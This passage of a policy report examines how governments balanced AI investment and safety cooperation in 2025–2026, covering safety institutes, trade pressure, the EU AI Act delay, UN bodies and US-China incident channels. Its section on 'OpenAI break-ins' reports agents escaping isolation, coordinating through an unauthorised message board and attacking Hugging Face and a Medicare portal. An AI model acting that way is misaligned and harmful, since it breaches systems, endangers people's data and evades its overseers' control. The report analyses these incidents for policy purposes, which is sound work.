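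By May 2026 the government was describing a different approach. Narayan told the House of Commons that it was building expertise in the institute, developing companies that check AI systems, and regulating AI "at the point of use". Regulating a hospital's use of a diagnostic system can protect patients, but it doesn't give anyone the right to examine a frontier model before release.

The institute still has no such right. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (November 2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the goodwill of AI companies. They consider it highly effective and say its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. A voluntary arrangement can work well while companies and their home government support it, but the September request showed how easily that government could interrupt it.

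A British law requiring companies to share new models with the institute might have made this harder, because the White House would have been asking them to break the law or delay releasing the models in Britain. Ministers might not have dared to enforce such a law against American companies, but they could at least have used it in negotiations.

US pressure can encourage safety regulation as well as discourage it, because American restrictions have given supporters of the bill a new argument. After the US government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would draw up red lines for AI systems and put them in the promised bill.

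### Digital taxes as leverage

A digital services tax is a tax on the sales, not the profits, of large technology companies. Britain's takes 2% of what search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from Britain, so most of the companies that pay it are American. The dispute over the tax, which is unrelated to AI testing, shows how the United States uses trade to change other countries' technology policies.

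In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to these taxes. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, found fewer than half as many such tax developments in the eight months after the order as in the eight months before. Besides Canada's withdrawal, Pakistan suspended a 5% tax on foreign companies, Brazil reportedly delayed a bill, and France was reportedly holding back from an increase. Some of these governments may have had domestic reasons too, but the threat of tariffs influenced several of them.

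Britain has resisted for longer, keeping its digital services tax out of the trade terms it agreed in May 2025. Trump threatened a "big tariff" on Britain in April 2026, and in June he promised a 100% tariff on any European country that introduced such a tax. In August the British government signalled that it might reconsider (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

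That concession was smaller than it sounded, because Britain would replace the tax only when a global solution was in place, according to a Politico report that Kirkwood cites. The government had already called the tax an interim measure in November 2025 and said it would prefer international reform. Campaigners still fear that ministers will trade the tax away, and they have some reason to. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before Burnham took office, British diplomats told American officials he would not target US technology companies.

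If the United States can use tariffs to change a tax, it could also use them to change a safety law. Washington could see a law that made American companies hand over their models as much like a tax on them. However, the United States wants some safety testing for its own security, and it has no similar interest in a British tax. That may be why it restored the institute's access to models within weeks but has campaigned against the tax for years.

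### Europe's 16-month delay

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules for everyday uses of AI on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, decide who gets a loan or help run a power grid. Companies have to assess the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws, which moved the date for most of these systems to 2 December 2027.

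The Commission said that companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, and that the bodies writing them were behind schedule. This was true, and a company can reasonably object to a deadline that falls before the standards are ready. But the Commission already knew about the problem in July 2025, when its spokesperson firmly ruled out any pause. More than 40 European business leaders, including the heads of Airbus, Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML, had just asked for a two-year delay.

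American pressure was also strong. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a delay amid pressure from the American government and large technology companies. Five days after the proposal appeared, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, openly offered lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium in return for changes to the EU's digital rules. But the Commission had already proposed to delay the high-risk rules, and Lutnick was mainly concerned with the laws on online platforms.

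The EU's trade agreement with the United States doesn't prove a bargain over the AI Act either. In August 2025 the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and adopt security requirements in line with American ones, but it didn't promise to delay the Act. The European Parliament approved the deal in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). It remained unclear whether the EU's laws on digital competition and online content would survive American pressure.

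The delay matters less for frontier AI than its length suggests, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that the Omnibus did not defer. These rules, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. The business leaders had asked the Commission to postpone them too. If Europe had been trading away safety to get data centres, these would have been the obvious rules to give up, since they apply directly to the companies with the most money to invest.

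People who apply for jobs or loans will still wait longer for protection. The EU probably softened these rules partly to help its own companies compete, so the delay is evidence that economic competition can weaken AI regulation. It is weaker evidence that competition for data centres has damaged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

### Deals that add conditions

Investment can also give a government the chance to ask for more security. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose links to Chinese technology companies had worried American officials. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems before the deal. Microsoft and G42 also accepted a binding agreement on security and responsible AI, which they had discussed with the American and Emirati governments.

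A month later G42 signed the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. In February 2025 it published a framework that sets out what it will do if its models could seriously help with biological attacks or cyberattacks. The investment didn't prevent either step, though it may not have caused them, since companies with no such deal did the same. But a company that needs American chips and partners has good reason to show that it can be trusted.

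Later agreements in the Gulf were much larger. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

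These conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and models away from China. They don't require G42 or Humain to test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, so a company could meet them all and still release a dangerous model. Still, better security at a data centre in Abu Dhabi reduces one of the dangers that safety institutes study, because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. Inspectors who can already check where chips are might later also check what companies use them for, if governments agreed.

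Britain has combined growth and safety more directly in its agreements with AI companies. In July 2025 it signed one with OpenAI that covered infrastructure investment and closer sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. The British technology department, DSIT, published a similar agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), days before the American suspension became public. In it, DSIT and Google DeepMind said they would work together on economic opportunities, AI security and preparations for much more powerful AI.

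Such agreements show that a government can get both investment and access to models, but they also make the two harder to separate. Officials who depend on a company for both may hesitate to publish a test result that embarrasses it, and they can't force the company to keep sharing its models if the relationship deteriorates.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The United States has also built larger groups of countries around AI supply chains. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and by mid-2026 the group had 24 signatories. In a declaration that isn't legally binding, members say they will cooperate on every part of the supply chain, including minerals, chip factories, energy, data centres and frontier models. They also promise to protect sensitive technology from countries they distrust and to respond to unfair trade practices such as dumping.

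Pax Silica treats frontier models mainly as products that members should be able to make, buy and protect. Its declaration includes a promise of trustworthy technology but no programme for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The UAE and Qatar, which have plenty of energy and money for data centres, joined in January 2026. India joined on 20 February, during the New Delhi summit.

Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea belong to both Pax Silica and the international network of AI institutes. Pax Silica could help the network if its members shared secure computers for testing or agreed on how to protect models from theft. But China is outside Pax Silica and has proposed its own international AI organisation. If Pax Silica's members come to treat model tests as sensitive technology, they may find it harder to share results with Chinese researchers.

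In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership. Signing it is poor evidence that a country has reduced its safety work, because a government can support growth and still test models, as the American government does through CAISI. It would be much better evidence if a signatory stopped sending staff or test results to the institutes' network.

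Membership of an American-led group doesn't guarantee access to American models either. Britain had signed the Pax Silica declaration and was agreeing a defence deal with Washington when the White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain's testers.

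## Which forms of safety cooperation have survived or grown

In July 2026, while governments were still bidding for data centres, the international network of AI safety institutes published its first joint guidance and the United Nations (UN) held its first meeting of all member states on AI. Two months later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. These events suggest that competition has not ended cooperation on safety, but nearly all of this work is voluntary, and much of the UN's part concerns subjects other than frontier AI.

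### The network drops "safety" from its name

The network of institutes dates from November 2024. The AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union (EU), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Belfield's list from September 2024 also includes Germany and Italy, which the network doesn't list separately from the EU. Kenya was added later.

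In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. America's CAISI hosted the meeting in the same month that the American government suspended its technology deal with Britain. The Trump administration stayed in the network and helped to run it, although it complains about international AI rules.

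Shared testing methods suit the United States, especially if other countries adopt American ones. NIST (2026) reported that the consensus in San Diego reflected much of CAISI's own work, and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network. A commitment based on national interest is weaker than one based on a shared wish to prevent disasters, but it may last longer under a government that distrusts the word "safety".

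The two leading institutes also changed their missions. When Britain's institute changed its name, it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus points out that in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. CAISI must now guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It therefore has to develop tests with countries whose laws it may oppose, and those countries might want to base new laws on the results.

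CAISI has agreements with more companies than it had under Joe Biden. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether CAISI's tests would use the early access.

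Other governments are still creating institutes. In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set one up, after a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against the country's financial system. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the institute will work with international partners on common standards. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it, much as regions do for data centres. The government hasn't yet settled what the institute should do if its researchers find a serious danger.

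### What the institutes have tested together

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, American, British and Singaporean specialists gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model three standard sets of questions on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. They met weekly, used two different software platforms, and recorded choices that can change a score, such as how random and how long the model's answers could be.

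None of these questions measures a dangerous capability. The specialists wanted to learn how differences in method affect the results when several institutes test the same model. Until they know that, one government can't safely rely on another's result.

A second exercise, closer to real dangers, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in another language. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, and every other member except the United States took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The account is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, so American officials may have decided to stay out before Donald Trump returned to office.

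The same three countries led a test of AI agents that the network published in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers subjects including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes were therefore still testing for dangers together months after national leaders had turned to investment.

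The network's main shared product since then is its guidance for outside evaluators, completed by members around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice. Evaluators should decide exactly what they want to measure, choose suitable tests, keep detailed logs and make their results comparable with other people's. They should also try hard to get the best performance a model can give, because an evaluator who gives an agent poor tools or too little time may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

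Members also published advice on harder questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. The French institute recommended starting with quick tests and running deeper ones only where those reveal signs of trouble, which is useful for a small team. The network plans to work on AI agents next.

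The guidance presents evaluation mainly as a service to people who want to use AI. The network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, says businesses and governments need good evaluators to decide how best to adopt AI (NAAIMES, 2026). The work can still be useful for safety despite this change of purpose, because a hospital and a weapons specialist can both use a reliable testing method. But members don't have to follow the guidance, and it doesn't give any institute the right to examine a model.

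In the example of two states with ten units each, only safety work that needed few units survived a race. The network's record fits that prediction fairly well. A few specialists can write guidance within months, whereas a permanent joint laboratory with its own chips would cost far more, and the members haven't built one.

Belfield's 2024 plan for an international AI agency has five phases: run the first tests of frontier models, develop the network, agree safeguards through the summits, monitor whether countries comply, and try out inspections of data centres. Governments have made progress on the first two but stalled at the third, because the summits stopped discussing risk thresholds. Belfield also expected a summit every six to twelve months, but the Geneva summit will take place sixteen months after the one in New Delhi.

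### Scientific reports and the UN

Scientific and diplomatic work has expanded more than the institutes' network has. None of the bodies in this table can bind a government or a company.

| Body | Who takes part | What it has produced | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Further editions |
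| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | A preliminary report in July 2026 | Short reports on single subjects, then a second annual report |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states, companies, researchers and campaigners | A two-day meeting in Geneva | A second meeting in New York in May 2027 |
| Hiroshima reporting scheme | Companies that choose to report on how they follow the G7's code of conduct | Published answers, and an updated questionnaire in May 2026 | Wider use of a common system for classifying incidents |

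The International AI Safety Report has influenced laws, though it is not binding. California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on it, according to Tanner and colleagues. At a discussion they helped to organise in July 2026, participants said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law. If American and Chinese officials classify risks in the same way, they will find it easier to share information about them. However, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, after backing the first.

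Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

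The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This may help the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree, but it leaves ministers free to accept the findings without acting on them. Critics have questioned whether the preliminary report establishes the panel's independence. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

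The Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 covered safe AI as well as opportunities, access for poorer countries, human rights and oversight. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for controls on autonomous weapons and for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. The American speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, focused on adoption and economic growth.

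Several participants in the July discussion valued the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI policy, while others found it abstract. The UN has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, while the panel has a three-year term. The Dialogue and the panel are good evidence that governments will still support international work on AI, but only part of that work is about the dangers of frontier models.

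The Hiroshima scheme has also survived with better technical tools and less political support. G7 leaders left it out of their June 2026 texts, a month after their ministers updated it. Companies can decline to report. The answers of those that do report show how they say they manage risk, but the scheme doesn't give inspectors the power to check.

Governments have negotiated one binding text, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The United States was among the first to sign it in 2024, but it had sought exemptions for private companies, which develop nearly all frontier models.

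### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI several times. They agreed to limit its role in nuclear decisions and arranged talks between senior officials in Geneva, as Kraus recounts. AI returned to the leaders' agenda in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw uncertain promise in the new consultation channels the two governments announced.

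American and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade consultations that September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own list of results.

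The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items and records a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called the subject "super intelligence", and said both sides had agreed to use that term, although the Chinese list doesn't use it.

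Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Less of what they reportedly agreed there is in writing.

| Subject | Written down | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' September lists | |
| Channel for incidents | Both governments' September lists | |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of the Shenzhen talks, as Xi's own view | |
| Minimum guardrails for AI | | Reports of the Shenzhen talks |
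| Humans in military decisions that use AI | | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

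Bessent described the military agreement to CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement sounds broader than the nuclear one Biden and Xi reached, since it would cover every military decision that uses AI. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Those details matter because a general who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice has little control over the decisions, despite being involved in each one.

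The incident channel is more useful because both governments have confirmed it. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In its list, China also promised another exchange on AI in November, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention one.

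These contacts grew while the contest for chips intensified. The United States tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who thought the new limits and an unfinished tariff deal could test the improvement in relations. The two governments can evidently talk about AI despite their rivalry, but their officials discuss it alongside tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the safety talks, just as one could interrupt cooperation under the British-American memorandum.

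### After the OpenAI break-ins

The incidents at OpenAI test whether a visible danger can bring governments back to working on AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age.

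Several governments responded:

- The European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned formal investigations as soon as that month.
- California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards.
- The United States and China agreed on their incident channel in September. The break-ins may have made it more attractive, but neither government's announcement gives them as the reason.

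Most of this was action by one authority under its own laws, so it doesn't count as multilateral safety work. A European investigation could still help other countries if the Commission published what it learned. The Australian case shows a gap in cooperation, because Australia belongs to both the institutes' network and Pax Silica but waited about three months for the news. The network has developed ways to test agents, but it has no public system for warning about agents that escape.

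Some governments had also returned to AI safety before July, so the OpenAI break-ins added to a change that was already under way. G7 ministers warned about cyberattacks in May, and Germany decided to create its institute in June. The Mythos debate, rather than the break-ins, had drawn wider attention to the German plan.

Investment policy hardly changed. The EU opened bidding for its gigafactories on 30 July, and Britain published its Data Centre Covenant in October. The Covenant's tests don't require a developer to show that the AI company renting its building can contain its agents. Governments gave more attention to safety without giving less to investment, which is evidence against a simple trade-off between the two. They might have reacted more strongly if they had not also wanted the companies' money, but one autumn is too little evidence to tell.

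### The companies' calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

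During such a wait, the company could still use the data centre's chips to serve customers, so a government could accept the plan and still compete for data centre construction. In these proposals, some of the richest companies were asking for rules, which complicates the argument that industry lobbying drives safety off the agenda.

The American government did not welcome them. Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from rivals. His concern is reasonable, because a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a start-up can. Trump had already told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg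 Casar proposed a much stricter law in September that would ban superintelligent AI, but it has not passed.

### China's alternative organisation

China is building its own institution for AI cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop AI together and narrow the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor ones.

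The participants in the July discussion were sceptical of the organisation. They noted that it had no Western members, few African ones and few senior signatories, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomacy. However, the discussion took place only days after the signing, and new organisations often start with vague promises.

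China's organisation deals mainly with access to AI and Pax Silica mainly with supply chains, and neither of these rival groups has taken over the work on catastrophic risks that the summits dropped. The institutes' network still does the most relevant technical work, but China isn't a member. The new groups could make it harder for China to join, because several participants feared that the groups would divide the world into two camps.

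At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy also invited organisations everywhere to pool their tests and testing skills. This could produce methods that rival the network's, but the network and the new group could also compare results on the same models. Britain and Singapore may be well placed to arrange such comparisons. Britain held its first AI dialogue with China in 2025, and an international statement of research priorities in AI safety is named after Singapore.

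### What middle powers could do

Middle powers such as Canada, Britain and France have money and expertise but can't match the United States or China in AI. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, argues that they need a way around Washington, and links this to Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe in September. One proposal is a "third stack", a shared set of open-weight models and varied hardware that these countries could use instead of American or Chinese systems.

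*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, concludes that this would work only if the countries agreed on common standards for buying and using AI. Together they would be a large customer, and their standards could require safety tests. But each country would be tempted to favour its own companies or make a separate deal with Washington, which might offer such deals to break up the group. A country may also be able to threaten to withhold minerals or cheap energy only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

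The same memo, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, finds that debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on shared catastrophic risks. Many governments see large-scale attacks or rogue agents as remote and worry more about depending on foreign companies. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models that month, the main reaction abroad was fear of an American "kill switch", though the episode also drew attention to what the models could do.

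This supports a limited version of the argument that the wish for independent AI displaces discussion of shared dangers. The memo doesn't show that these governments cared more about catastrophic risk before they began to seek sovereignty, and many may never have made such risk a priority.

The United States could offer these countries guaranteed access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. This would resemble Belfield's proposal to make access to chips conditional on safety rules. However, the countries would need to trust an American promise soon after losing access without warning. Countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, could ask for firmer guarantees than others.

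### Dangers that cross between blocs

Allies can do a lot without their rivals. They can test models already on sale, as the British and American institutes did with China's Kimi K3, tell each other about flaws in software they all use, and refuse to buy systems that fail their tests. Even a small country can use these measures to protect its hospitals from attackers in any bloc.

However, testers in one bloc can't examine a model that a company in the other bloc keeps for its own use, and they may not learn if it escapes or thieves copy it. Allies also can't safely slow their own companies for long if they believe the other side will continue, so Amodei's proposals would work better with some Chinese agreement. Once a company anywhere publishes an open-weight model, no government can recall every copy.

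The participants in the July discussion suggested starting with narrow problems that both countries share, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model or report AI risks to the financial system. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much without such cooperation. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI as a major subject at the Assembly in September, but the incident channel came from the Trump-Xi summit that followed.

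That channel also depends on companies telling governments about incidents, because a government can warn another about a runaway agent only if it knows about the agent. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents to their own governments within hours would make the channel much more useful.
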